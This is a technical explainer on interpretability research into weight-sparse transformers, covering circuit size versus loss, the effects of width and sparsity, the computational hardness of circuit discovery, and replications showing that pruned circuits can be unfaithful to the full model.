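A model is on the frontier if no other model is better on either loss or circuit size and at least as good on the other. Suppose one model has a loss of 1.1 and circuits of 1,000 edges, while another has a loss of 1.0 and circuits of 2,000 edges. The first has smaller circuits and the second has a lower loss, so both can be on the frontier. If a third model had a loss of 1.0 and circuits of 1,000 edges, neither of them would be on the frontier.

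Raising L0 at a fixed total lowers the loss but makes the circuits larger, as in the move from the first of these models to the second. Widening the model at a fixed L0 improves the frontier, as with the third model. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers can use this gain to get smaller circuits at the same performance or a more capable model at the same level of interpretability.

The benefit of width is unlikely to be an artefact of the search for circuits. A wider model has more nodes to search through, which should make its circuits look larger, but they were smaller.

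However, part of the effect may come from counting edges, because a circuit with the same number of nodes has fewer edges at a lower density. The frontier plot gives only edge counts, so it doesn't show how much the number of nodes changes.

### Why a wider model does better

Wider models have smaller circuits partly because each neuron has fewer connections and there is more room to keep concepts apart. Their loss is also lower, even with the same number of nonzero weights. One reason is that a wider model can represent anything a narrower one can, by leaving the extra neurons and channels unconnected. It can also connect its neurons in many patterns that don't fit into the narrower model.

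We can estimate how much information such a pattern holds. Choosing one of eight equally likely options takes three bits, because 2³ = 8. If a model has N weights in total, the number of ways to choose which L0 of them are nonzero is approximately

(eN / L0)^L0

as long as L0 is a small fraction of N. The base-2 logarithm of this number gives the information in bits:

L0 · log₂(eN / L0)

Gao and colleagues use a rougher version of this estimate, in which the information grows with L0 · log N. The table applies the fuller formula to three 8-layer models, each with 4 million nonzero weights. It counts only the weights in the attention and MLP blocks, with four MLP neurons per residual channel.

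| Residual channels | Total weights | Density | Incoming weights per neuron | Bits per nonzero weight | Bits for the whole pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 100 million | 4% | 41 | 6.1 | 24 million |
| 2,048 | 400 million | 1% | 20 | 8.1 | 32 million |
| 4,096 | 1,600 million | 0.25% | 10 | 10.1 | 40 million |

Doubling the width quadruples the number of positions each nonzero weight can occupy, which adds two bits per nonzero weight (log₂ 4 = 2). These bits count the possible patterns, and training may not find a good one. Still, the extra positions suggest how a model could improve without more nonzero weights.

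Widening the model is an inefficient way to add this information. Going from 2,048 to 4,096 channels adds 8 million bits and 1.2 billion weights, nearly all of them zero. The 2,048-channel model could gain the same 8 million bits by raising its L0 from 4 million to about 5.2 million, and this estimate excludes the information in the values of the added nonzero weights. But the average neuron would have about 27 incoming weights instead of 10, and the circuits would probably grow.

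Widening a model at a fixed L0 must also stop helping at some point, because each neuron gets fewer connections. In an 8-layer model with 0.9 million nonzero weights out of 1.9 billion, the average neuron has about two incoming weights. If the width doubled again, it would have about one, and a neuron with a single incoming weight can't combine information from different channels. A model this sparse needs more nonzero weights to make much use of additional neurons.

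### Activation sparsity and longer training

Mild activation sparsity improves the frontier between loss and circuit size. But Gao and colleagues found that, with L0 and total parameter count fixed, models with very sparse activations had higher loss and larger circuits than other models. The best level of activation sparsity could be different for much larger models.

Weight sparsity seems to reduce the need for sparse activations. Gao and colleagues report that, with sparse weights, more activations can be nonzero before features become polysemantic.

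Training on more text, like raising L0, generally lowers the loss but makes the circuits larger. Gao and colleagues found that it generally did not improve the frontier at the amounts of text they used. They don't explain why the circuits grow. One possibility is that a model trained for longer learns rarer patterns and has to fit them into the same number of connections, so more of its nodes serve several purposes.

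This result makes it harder to improve weight-sparse models in the usual way, by adding parameters and training on more text. Only adding zero weights improves their capability without making their circuits larger. Comparisons between small and large models therefore need to state each model's training length, L0 and total parameter count.

### Width in a model with sparse activations

In a separate test of how width and sparsity interact, Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 small models on about 4.9 billion tokens of children's stories. Each has 5 layers, 256 residual channels and 8 attention heads. Each MLP block has between 256 and 16,384 neurons, and the number that can be active at a given token is 8, 16, 32, 64 or unlimited. In the models with a limit, the active share ranges from a quarter of the neurons to about one in 2,000.

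These models have dense weights, so they don't test the limit on nonzero parameters that Gao and colleagues describe. The largest have about 43 million weights in their attention and MLP blocks, nearly all nonzero.

The final loss fits a simple formula:

loss ≈ 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

where M is the number of neurons in an MLP block divided by 256, and K is the number that can be active. The formula accounts for about 94% of the variation in loss between the models. Doubling the number of neurons lowers the loss by about 2.6%, and doubling the number that can be active lowers it by about 1%.

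Width can therefore make up for sparsity. Suppose that K falls from 64 to 8, a factor of eight. To keep the loss the same, M has to rise by a factor of

8^(0.015 / 0.038) ≈ 8^0.4 ≈ 2.3

so a model with a little more than twice as many neurons can do equally well with one-eighth as many active. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that highly sparse language models may not need to sacrifice performance. Their evidence comes from one small architecture trained on simple stories, with the same random seed for every model, so it is uncertain whether the exponents would hold at larger scales.

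Some of the added neurons are also almost never active. With 8,192 neurons per block and a limit of 8 active, 3.5% were dead, meaning they were active on fewer than one in a million tokens. With 16,384 neurons and the same limit, 22.9% were dead. This is partly why the researchers chose the 8,192-neuron model for the rest of their work.

Increasing width improved interpretability much less than sparsity did. In the test based on written descriptions of neurons, a dense model with 8,192 neurons per block scored 67%, compared with 61% for the dense model with 1,024 and 87% for the sparse model. The weight-sparse results are consistent with this, because the gain in interpretability there also came from adding neurons without adding connections.

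To see what happens when a layer has fewer neurons, the researchers also trained a dense MLP block with 1,024 neurons to imitate a sparse one with 8,192. They then measured which neurons in the two blocks tended to be active together. Each neuron in the large block corresponded mainly to about 20 in the small one, while each neuron in the small block corresponded mainly to about 150 in the large one. For example, one neuron in the small block combined four unrelated functions, including one related to parts of the body and another to expressions of time.

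The superposition hypothesis predicts this for a network with too few neurons. But the small block also had no limit on how many of its neurons could be active, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of width from that of activation sparsity.

Korznikov and colleagues also extracted circuits, but only from the 8,192-neuron sparse model. For each of 16 prompts, they looked for a small set of MLP neurons that kept the expected next word at 95% or more of its original probability when they set all other MLP neurons to zero. They found such a set of at most 50 neurons for 15 of the prompts, with a median of 12. For a sentence about a hungry boy looking for something to do, 11 neurons were enough to predict "eat".

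The small sizes of these circuits are not directly comparable with the sizes Gao and colleagues report, because each of Korznikov and colleagues' circuits covers a single prompt instead of a whole task, and its size is a count of neurons instead of edges. All 16 circuits come from the same model, so they provide no evidence about how circuits change as a model grows.

### The limit of tens of millions

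Gao and colleagues' warning about models with more than tens of millions of nonzero parameters goes slightly beyond the data they show. The highest L0 marked in any of their plots is 14.8 million. The frontier up to that point shows a trade-off, and the paper gives no threshold at which circuits suddenly become unreadable. So it is unclear whether larger models failed in some particular way or whether the researchers couldn't make them wide enough. They say they are unlikely to be able to train drastically larger models without more efficient software.

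To keep connections per neuron constant, the number of neurons has to grow in proportion to L0. If the number of layers stays the same, the total parameter count then grows with the square of L0, which may be why the problem gets harder. Raising L0 tenfold, from 14.8 million to 148 million, would take the largest model from 1.9 billion total parameters to 190 billion, slightly more than GPT-3 has. Even with connections per neuron held constant, circuits might grow, since a more capable model could use more steps for the same task.

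Adding neurons through extra layers would take fewer total parameters than widening the existing layers. Ten times as many layers of the same width would raise the total only tenfold, to about 19 billion. But the published frontier comes from models with a fixed number of layers, so it doesn't show how depth affects circuit size. A deeper model could spread a computation over more layers, which would make its circuits longer.

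Gao and colleagues suggest that much wider models might also get rid of the polysemantic nodes that remain in their circuits. They note that sparse autoencoders often have millions of hidden units, whereas their models have thousands of residual channels. An 8-layer transformer with a million residual channels would have about 96 trillion weights in its attention and MLP blocks. If only 15 million of them were nonzero, most of its 32 million MLP neurons would have no incoming connection, so a model that wide would need far more nonzero weights.

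They also suggest combining weight sparsity with a mixture of experts, so that the model uses only some of its nonzero weights for each token. They hope, but haven't shown, that this would allow a higher L0 without more superposition, much as weight sparsity allows more nonzero activations.

No later work appears to have reported small circuits in a weight-sparse model beyond this range. Barez and colleagues repeat the warning in their 2026 survey. Follow-up studies have mostly examined small models more closely. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, for instance, used two weight-sparse models with densities of about 1% and 2%. One came from Gao and colleagues and the other from the replication in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*.

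Research on larger models has instead started from dense ones. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximate weight matrices in trained models, each as the product of two sparse matrices. They did this for all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small, but for only one matrix in Qwen3.5-27B. Both models were trained without a sparsity constraint, so the results don't show how large a model can get when it is weight-sparse from the start.

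## Why are circuits harder to trace when there are more connections?

Gao and colleagues traced three circuits by hand. One closes strings, one counts brackets and one tracks the type of a variable. The last two have many more connections to the rest of the network than the first, and the researchers found both harder to explain.

### Counting brackets

The model predicts whether a list closes with `]` or `]]` by measuring how common opening brackets have been in the text so far.

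A head in layer 2 detects opening brackets and spreads its attention over the whole context, so its output at the final token is an average over all the tokens. The head writes this average to a residual channel, where a larger value means deeper nesting.

A head in layer 4 then takes its query from the depth channel and applies a threshold. In a nested list, the score is far above the attention sink, so the head writes a positive value to a channel that Gao and colleagues label "nested list close", and the model predicts `]]`. In a flat list, the score is low, so the sink takes most of the attention and the head writes almost nothing.

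An average is not a count, so the circuit should fail on certain inputs. Suppose that each opening bracket contributes 1, every other token contributes 0, and the threshold is 0.15:

| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | `]` |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | `]]` |
| Flat list after a comment with an unmatched bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | `]]` (wrong) |
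| Long nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | `]` (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues produced both errors in the real model. An unmatched opening bracket in a code comment made it close a flat list with `]]`. A very long nested list diluted the average and made the unpruned model predict `]`. This second error varied with the strength of the signal in the depth channel.

Correctly predicting which inputs break the circuit is better evidence for the explanation than good performance on the task, because a wrong explanation would be unlikely to identify those inputs. The long-list error also appears in dense models of similar capability, so it isn't specific to sparse training. The dense models may still have a different circuit, since other mechanisms that average over the context could fail in the same way.

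### Tracking a variable's type

The variable task depends on a line such as `current = set()` or `current = ""`. The token that reveals the type, `set()` or `""`, doesn't contain the variable's name, so there would be nothing at that token for a head that matches on the name to match.

The circuit solves this in two steps. First, a head in layer 4 that attends to recent tokens copies the embedding of `current` to the `set()` or `""` token, so that position holds both the name and the type. Second, when `current` appears again, a head in layer 6 uses the name's embedding as both query and key. The match gives that earlier position a high attention score, and the head copies the type from there to the final token.

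Gao and colleagues inferred this algorithm by inspecting the circuit, and they present it with less confidence than their account of string closing. The circuit doesn't separate completely into nodes with one clear meaning each. In their blog post, they describe such accounts as partial explanations that still predict the model's behaviour.

### Connections to the rest of the network

For each circuit, the researchers counted the edges that connect its main components to the rest of the network:

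| Circuit | Components counted | Edges to the rest of the network |
|---|---|---|
| String closing | 2 neurons, 1 query-key channel, 1 value channel | 41 |
| Variable type | 4 query-key channels, 3 value channels | 100 |
| Bracket counting, simplified | 6 channels | 283 |
| Bracket counting, parts left out of the simplified circuit | 11 attention channels, 48 neurons | 1,217 |

The string-closing circuit uses 9 of its 41 edges. A researcher with task data, meaning prompts that call for one behaviour, can find those 9 by ablating nodes and checking whether the model still succeeds. Without task data, the researcher has to consider all 41. That is feasible by hand, but the full bracket-counting circuit has 1,500 edges. Gao and colleagues think it would probably be difficult to make progress on that circuit without task data, and that the same may be true of the 100-edge variable circuit.

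The number of paths to trace multiplies with each step in a circuit. If every component has 10 incoming connections, someone working backwards from the output through three steps has 10³ = 1,000 paths to consider. With 50 incoming connections, there are 125,000. Raising L0 without adding neurons gives the average neuron more connections, which creates more paths. The published experiments don't show how many of these extra paths matter to a given behaviour.

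Three circuits are also too few to establish a cutoff. They differ in both the number of components and the number of edges per component. The variable circuit has about 14 edges per component, the simplified bracket circuit has about 47, and the parts left out of the simplified circuit have about 21.

Tracing circuits without task data matters because researchers can only write tasks for behaviours they already suspect. Task data can also hide part of what a component does. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* tries to avoid this problem, and its workshop version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, cites earlier findings that a component can have different functions on different inputs. For example, a neuron that looks like a quote detector on string prompts might do something else on other training data.

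### Shared nodes and smeared concepts

Some of the outside connections exist because circuits share nodes, which Gao and colleagues observed in the harder tasks. A shared node is harder to interpret because its activation can be high for reasons unrelated to the behaviour under study, and its outgoing edges lead into several circuits.

Researchers have also observed single concepts spread over several nodes, which increases the number of edges as well as the number of nodes. If one channel holds a concept and one neuron reads it, there is one edge. If three channels hold the concept and three neurons read it, there can be nine. Ablating one of the three channels may also have only a small effect, which makes each channel look less important than the concept is.

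The cause of the smearing is uncertain. It could be a lack of width, but Gao and colleagues also suggest that a small amount of superposition across groups of a few nodes might be fundamentally advantageous for a model. If so, training would keep producing superposition in wider models, and researchers would have to interpret small groups of nodes together.

A further conjecture is that sharing and smearing get worse as L0 rises, because a looser limit on nonzero weights should make it easier to spread a concept over many nodes. That would fit the larger circuits found at higher L0, but Gao and colleagues didn't measure how many nodes each concept occupies as L0 changes.

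### Redundant paths

The bracket-counting model computes nesting depth more than once. One head in layer 3 essentially repeats layer 2's computation, and another copies layer 2's result. Both add to the signal in the depth channel. Neurons in the layer 7 MLP then adjust the strength of the final output.

The automated search can't merge these paths, because it can keep or remove a node but can't make a remaining node stronger. Suppose layer 2 writes 1 to a channel, layer 3 adds 2 more, and a later head responds only when the total is above 2. Removing either layer leaves a total of 2 or less, so the head stops responding and the search has to keep both. A researcher can instead multiply layer 2's output by three and drop layer 3. The search can rescale the model's final scores, but that wouldn't help because the head still wouldn't respond.

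Gao and colleagues used one rescaling in the depth channel and another in the "nested list close" channel to remove about four-fifths of the circuit's outside edges. To check the second, they replaced the layer 7 MLP's output with a linear function. This raised the pretraining loss by 0.000058 nats per token, while setting the output to zero raised it by 0.000269. The linear function thus preserved a little over three-quarters of the output's contribution, so the MLP was mostly changing the strength of a signal already present.

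Redundancy has been observed to make one circuit harder to trace. Models with more nonzero weights may have more redundancy, since they have more weights to spare for computing the same thing twice, but nobody appears to have measured this.

### Too many candidate circuits

Each additional node doubles the number of possible circuits, because a circuit can either include it or leave it out. A model with 180,000 nodes has 2^180,000 possible circuits, a number with more than 54,000 digits. Even if researchers knew that the circuit had 12 nodes, they would still have about 2 × 10⁵⁴ possibilities to search. If they searched for edges directly, each additional nonzero weight would double the number of possible circuits.

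The problem appears even in toy networks. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes experiments with small networks trained to compute logic gates from two inputs. The number of circuits grew so fast that the researchers tested only those that left out more than 30% of the network's components. The number of possible interpretations of a single circuit also grew exponentially with its size. If each node in a circuit has two plausible meanings, 10 nodes allow 1,024 combinations.

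Practical searches avoid testing every set, but they can then miss a smaller circuit. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. Six nodes compute the following values:

| Node | Value |
|---|---|
| v₁ | x₂ |
| v₂ and v₃ | x₁ |
| v₄ and v₅ | x₁ ⊕ x₂ |
| v₆ | x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0 |

The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network combines all six values with ⊕. Any value combined with itself gives 0, so the pairs cancel and the output is x₂.

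Suppose a search has reduced the network to v₁, v₂ and v₃, which together still produce x₂ because v₂ and v₃ cancel each other. Removing any one of the three gives a wrong output, so a search that removes one node at a time stops here. But removing v₂ and v₃ together would leave v₁, which is enough on its own. The pair v₂ and v₄ also produces x₂, since x₁ ⊕ x₁ ⊕ x₂ = x₂, and neither node does so alone. Someone who found that pair would have a correct circuit with no unnecessary nodes, but not the smallest circuit.

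Stronger guarantees require more tests. About 18 tests are enough to find a working circuit in a 180,000-node model if only one node in the circuit has to be essential. Ensuring that every node is essential can take a number of tests proportional to the square of the number of nodes, or about 32 billion. The three-node circuit in the example would meet even that guarantee. Gao and colleagues' search ends by finding the cutoff at which one fewer node would miss the target loss. This guarantees roughly one essential node, so it is unsurprising that they had to remove leftover nodes by hand.

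### What the hardness results imply

A better search algorithm is unlikely to remove this problem in general. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied the problem of deciding whether, given a multi-layer perceptron, one input and a number u, there is a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on that input.

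They proved that this question is NP-complete. A proposed circuit is quick to check, but no known algorithm can always find one in time polynomial in the size of the network, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The problem is even harder if the circuit has to match the network on all possible inputs, because just checking a proposed circuit can require ruling out a mismatch on every input.

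The problem is still hard when the network is shallow or the circuit is small. Accepting an approximate answer doesn't make it easy either, at least for the kinds of approximation that Adolfi and colleagues considered. For example, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can guarantee finding a circuit whose size is within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one.

Adolfi and colleagues did not examine the number of connections per neuron, so their results don't directly show whether weight sparsity makes circuits easier to trace. But in the networks they constructed for one of the proofs, most weights are zero and many neurons have only two incoming connections. Having few nonzero weights is therefore not enough to rule out the hard cases.

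These worst-case results show that, under the same assumptions, any efficient algorithm will fail on some networks, but trained networks needn't be among them. Trained networks might have a structure that makes their circuits easier to find, such as several redundant circuits for the same behaviour. Adolfi and colleagues allow for this, though they think the evidence so far is against it. They also point out that the single-input problem can be translated into satisfiability, the problem of whether some assignment of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Satisfiability is also NP-complete, but existing solvers often work reasonably well on it in practice.

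The results also don't match Gao and colleagues' problem exactly, because Adolfi and colleagues require the circuit to reproduce the network's output, whereas Gao and colleagues require a low average loss on a set of prompts. Small circuits can be hard to find without being rare or invalid. The string-closing circuit performs its task whether or not a smaller one exists. The hardness results mainly explain why a measured circuit size is only an upper limit on the size of the smallest circuit.

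A lower bound would show how much smaller a circuit could be, and Hadad and colleagues show how to compute one. They look for blocking sets, which are groups of nodes from which every working circuit must include at least one. If {A, B} and {C, D} are both blocking sets, every working circuit needs at least two nodes, one from each. The method assumes that adding nodes never breaks a working circuit, and the researchers describe conditions under which this holds. They tested groups of up to three nodes in small image classifiers, but a 180,000-node model has about 10¹⁵ groups of three.

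Formal guarantees are also slow to check. On one image dataset, Hadad and colleagues needed about 50 minutes on average to find a circuit that provably stays close to the network's output under all small changes to the input. An ordinary search that tested only sampled inputs took about a quarter of a second. The circuits were similar in size, averaging 19 and 16 components respectively.

### Large behaviours and human labour

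Some behaviours may need large circuits even if a model separates its concepts well. To close a string, the model has to carry one fact from one place to another, and tracking a variable's type takes two attention steps. A behaviour that combines dozens of facts would presumably need many more nodes. Gao and colleagues attribute part of the expected growth in circuit size to their use of single neurons and channels as units, which makes explanations very detailed. It is reasonable to expect this growth, but they can't test for it with their 20 simple tasks.

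At about one researcher-day per circuit, explaining a thousand behaviours would take one person roughly four working years. Circuits larger than these three would probably each take longer.

Gao and colleagues consider a pessimistic case in which some complex behaviour has no simple description. Removing superposition, merging redundant paths and finding the smallest circuit would still leave something too complicated for a person to understand. They say this would limit the promise of ambitious mechanistic interpretability, including methods that don't use sparse weights. A large circuit alone can't confirm this case, because smearing, redundancy and a poor search can all make a simple computation look complicated.

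## Does a pruned circuit show what the model computes?

A pruned circuit performs its task because the search keeps only sets of nodes that do, but the full model may perform it differently. Faithfulness is the degree to which a circuit reflects what the full model computes. Gao and colleagues write that their circuits improve substantially on earlier work with such small nodes, but are "by no means maximally faithful". The ICML abstract keeps the preprint's statement that they validated the circuits "with considerable rigor".

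### Sufficiency and necessity

Both of the basic tests replace some activations with averages. Let zᵢ be the activation of node i and μᵢ its average. Yan and colleagues define the two tests for their own circuit units in this way:

| Test | Nodes in the circuit | All other nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency: does the circuit alone perform the task? | zᵢ | μᵢ |
| Necessity: does the model fail without the circuit? | μᵢ | zᵢ |

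Gao and colleagues report that each circuit reaches the target loss when everything else in the model is mean-ablated. When they instead ablated only the circuit, a tiny fraction of the model's nodes, the model did far worse on the task. Removing larger circuits caused slightly more damage.

The necessity result is more informative than the sufficiency result. The search optimises for sufficiency but not necessity, so passing the sufficiency test mainly shows that the search worked. However, a faithful circuit can fail the necessity test if the model has a second path that does the same job. An incomplete circuit can also pass it, because removing a few essential nodes is enough to break the model.

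Some researchers turn the two tests into scores. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses

( m(C) − m(∅) ) / ( m(M) − m(∅) )

where m is a measure of task performance, C is the circuit alone, M is the full model and ∅ is the model with every node ablated. Suppose m is the gap between the scores of the right and wrong tokens. If the gap is 4 in the full model, 0 with everything ablated and 3.8 in the circuit, the result is 0.95. The paper calls this ratio faithfulness, although it only measures sufficiency. A second score, completeness, measures what remains after ablating the circuit, and should be close to 0.

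### What to put in place of an activation

The result of either test depends on the replacement value. Suppose a node's activation is 4 when a string opens with a single quote and 6 when it opens with a double quote, and that its average over the pretraining data is 1. On a single-quote prompt, the common methods give these values:

| Method | Replacement | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | 0 |
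| Mean ablation | Average over the pretraining data | 1 |
| Activation patching | Value from the other prompt in the pair | 6 |
| Resampling | Value from a random piece of pretraining text | Any value the node takes there |

The choice of data to average over also matters. With an average over the task prompts alone, the node would be fixed at 5, which still carries the information that the current position is inside a string. Averaging over all the pretraining data removes most of that information, so the circuit has to compute it. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* lists six ways in which ablation experiments differ and argues that the choice of ablation partly determines which task the circuit is for.

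Activation patching has the same problem in a stronger form, since it preserves anything the two paired prompts share. In one of Gao and colleagues' variable-tracking tasks, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, though the name varies across pairs. Patching a node that carries the name replaces it with the same name, so nothing changes and the node seems irrelevant. The resulting circuit omits the step that copies the name, even though the model needs it. In early experiments, the researchers got good scores much more easily with patching, but found the circuits unsatisfying when they looked at them.

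Patching does have the advantage of using values that the model produces. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) uses it for this reason. If zeroing an edge hurts the model, the edge may have been important, or zero may just be a value the edge doesn't normally carry.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) replaces each component with the constant that minimises the ablated model's expected loss, which makes it a good way to measure how much the model needs that component. It also finds smaller circuits with lower loss than earlier methods, but a smaller circuit isn't necessarily more faithful. A researcher who picks the ablation method by circuit size could end up with worse explanations.

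### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, is a stricter test, and Gao and colleagues think some version of it is necessary for full confidence in a circuit. It has two conditions:

1. If an explanation treats two values of a node as meaning the same thing, swapping one for the other should not affect performance.
2. If an explanation treats a node as irrelevant, replacing its activation with any value it takes during pretraining should not affect performance.

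For example, suppose we claim that a neuron's activation is above 2 exactly when the current token is a variable that holds a string. The first condition requires the circuit to work equally well whether the activation is 2.1 or 7, provided both values occur in real text.

Gao and colleagues' circuits are not fully faithful by this standard. They meet the first condition on only some tasks. In early results, the second condition alone was much harder to satisfy than the mean-ablation criterion.

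Resampling is much harder on a circuit than mean ablation because it can add noise. Suppose 100 nodes outside the circuit each write either 0.1 or −0.1 to a channel, with an average of zero. Mean ablation removes their contribution entirely. Drawing each value independently at random instead gives a total with a standard deviation of √100 × 0.1 = 1, which can drown out a circuit signal of 0.5. In the full model, the writes may normally offset one another, in which case the circuit depends on a pattern that its diagram leaves out.

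The researchers still defend mean ablation against three objections from Chan and colleagues. The first is that a node's average can be a value it never takes, as when a node that is always 1 or −1 averages 0. They reply that this matters only if the circuit depends on the ablated nodes, and that unusual activations should hurt performance much more often than they help. The second objection is that mean ablation affects measured performance unpredictably. They think these effects are more likely to make circuits look too large than too small. The third is that mean ablation removes variation the model relies on. The necessity test reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

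The reply to the first objection is convincing for a randomly chosen set of nodes. But a search tries many sets and keeps one that works, so it can find the rare cases in which unusual activations help.

### A replication finds misleading circuits

Drori's February 2026 replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, gives evidence that this happens. Its models have two layers and were trained on 2 billion tokens of SimpleStories. Three are weight-sparse, with 0.5, 0.9 and 1.3 million nonzero parameters, and one is dense, with 1.4 million. All the circuits discussed below were pruned using zero ablation.

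The tasks are the two pronoun tasks and the punctuation task described earlier. A typical he/she prompt is "when leo ran to the beach", and in the him/her task the pronoun has to match the first of two names. All three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on both pronoun tasks. On the punctuation task, two of the three had smaller circuits than the dense model, but the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable. For example, one node in the him/her circuit is positive when the first name is female and negative when it is male, and it lowers the score for "him".

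Drori then changed the he/she task so that the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. No model would learn to continue a story this way, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, or a probability of about 95% for the "correct" word. The ordinary task needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss, but the search can evidently construct a behaviour by choosing what to remove. Drori points out that earlier work found similar methods could make a network with random weights perform vision tasks.

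The number of possible circuits helps explain this. A two-layer model with 1,024 residual channels, laid out like Gao and colleagues' models, has about 22,500 nodes, so there are about 10⁹⁸ ways to choose 30 of them. For almost any simple behaviour, a few of these sets may produce it by chance.

Another circuit performed the real he/she task without an important part of the model's method. In the full model, an attention head attends from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit has no query or key nodes for that head, so the head attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because its value nodes respond strongly to names and very weakly to everything else, so the average over all tokens contains little except the name. Someone reading the circuit would conclude that the model doesn't need to find the name, but the full model does find it.

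Some nodes also behave differently after pruning, so an accurate description of them in the pruned model would be wrong for the full model. One node from the him/her task is positive on male names in the full model but negative on female names in the pruned one. Another node's activation at the final token indicates the gender of the first name in the pruned model, but doesn't depend on that name at all in the full model. A third separates questions from statements only after pruning.

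### Two rules that fit the same prompts

Drori's last experiment tested whether a circuit predicts how the full model behaves on new inputs. The prompts used for pruning in the him/her task always contained one male and one female name, so two rules gave the right answer:

| First name | Second name | Correct word | Match the first name | Take the opposite of the second name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
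| Leo | Mia | him | him | him |
| Rita | Alex | her | her | her |
| Leo | Alex | him | him | her |
| Rita | Mia | her | her | him |

Only the last two rows distinguish the rules, and prompts like these were absent from the pruning data.

Drori ran the search 100 times on the model with 3,072 residual channels, changing only the random starting masks and the order of the data. The circuit reached a loss below 0.15 in 77 runs. Many of these circuits gave almost no probability to the correct word when both names had the same gender, so they were following the second rule. The full model was right 81% of the time on the same prompts.

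Drori concludes that the full model must have been using the first rule. The model might also partly use the second, since it did better (89%) on prompts with different genders. In that case the search would have found a real but minor part of the model's method. The circuit would still be a poor guide to the model's behaviour, and the other runs show that the same settings can lead to a circuit with the opposite behaviour.

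Adding same-gender prompts to the task would fix this case, because circuits that follow the second rule would no longer reach the target loss. But the researcher has to know which inputs distinguish the possible rules, and that is much easier with pronouns than with a behaviour nobody understands yet.

Gao and colleagues checked two of their hand-studied circuits against the unpruned model, which gives them evidence that Drori's examples lack. They tested the constant query in the string-closing circuit by changing the unpruned model, and they used the bracket-counting circuit to correctly predict some of that model's errors. These checks make it less likely that the two mechanisms are artifacts of the search. The paper describes such checks only for circuits studied by hand, but its average circuit sizes also include many circuits that nobody studied this way.

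### How normalisation can inflate a signal

A small circuit can achieve a low loss by exploiting the model's normalisation layers. RMSNorm divides every residual channel by the root mean square of all the channels, so if most channels shrink, it enlarges the rest.

Suppose the full model has 100 channels, where 99 have a magnitude of 2 and the last carries a signal of 0.5 towards the right answer. The root mean square is about 2, so normalization divides the signal down to 0.25. If pruning sets the other 99 channels to zero, the root mean square falls to 0.05 and the normalized signal becomes 10. The circuit now makes the right prediction with high confidence, although it supplies only a small part of what the full model uses.

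Drori found that the residual stream entering the final normalisation layer was smaller in pruned models. To prevent this effect, Drori ran the full model on each batch, saved the divisors from its normalisation layers, and reused them in the pruned model. The circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss.

Freezing the normalisation in this way had mixed effects on faithfulness. The circuits did better on same-gender prompts in the model with 3,072 channels, but worse in the model with 1,024. Drori still thinks freezing is the right choice, but says chance may have affected the comparison, because all 100 runs for a given model and task shared the settings from a single round of tuning.

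Gao and colleagues' search also allows a similar boost through a multiplier for the model's final scores, which they fit after pruning. Multiplying those scores has nearly the same effect as enlarging the stream just before the unembedding, so freezing the last normalisation layer would do little unless they also removed the multiplier.

### What the replication leaves open

Drori blames the pruning method and says the results provide little evidence about whether weight-sparse training is promising. A model could have small, faithful circuits that the search misses because it finds even smaller, unfaithful ones first.

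It is also unclear how many of the problems would remain with mean ablation. Drori later suspected that mean ablation would have been more faithful than zero ablation, even though it produced larger circuits. A commenter on the post reported that zero ablation generally produced larger circuits in other experiments, so the difference in size seems to vary.

As a next step, Drori proposes finding a good measure of faithfulness, changing the search to satisfy it, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits than dense ones. Finding a good measure is difficult. In one attempt, Drori ranked all of a model's nodes by how much ablating each one raised the task loss, then counted how many of the top 20 were in the circuit. Every circuit examined scored poorly. But the missing nodes were often active on most tokens and had no obvious meaning, so they may only have kept the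 model's activations in their usual range. Adding them to the circuit might not make it a better explanation.

Other methods for tracing circuits have similar problems. A cross-layer transcoder is a transcoder whose dictionary entries can write to several later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests them on a toy logic model whose true circuit is known. The transcoders could replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations, which matched the model's behaviour but hid how it worked.

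### Random and adversarial ablation

A commenter on Drori's post suggested a remedy. The commenter works on parameter decomposition, which splits a trained model's weights into a sum of simple parts. Researchers who use this method face a similar problem when they look for the parts that matter.

Suppose node A adds 3 to the score of the right answer and node B subtracts 3. Ablating both leaves the score unchanged, so a search that always ablates everything outside the circuit can leave both out, even though ablating only A would lower the score by 3. With many nodes to choose from, the search can find other combinations whose effects cancel. The remedy is to require the circuit to work for many different choices of which outside nodes are ablated.

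*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) does this by partly ablating each component by a random amount. Every component has a causal importance g between 0 and 1, and its contribution is multiplied by

g + (1 − g) · r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the component is always left intact. If g is 0, the multiplier can be anything from 0 to 1, and the model's output should stay the same in every case. For a pruned circuit, g would be 1 for the nodes in the circuit and 0 for the rest.

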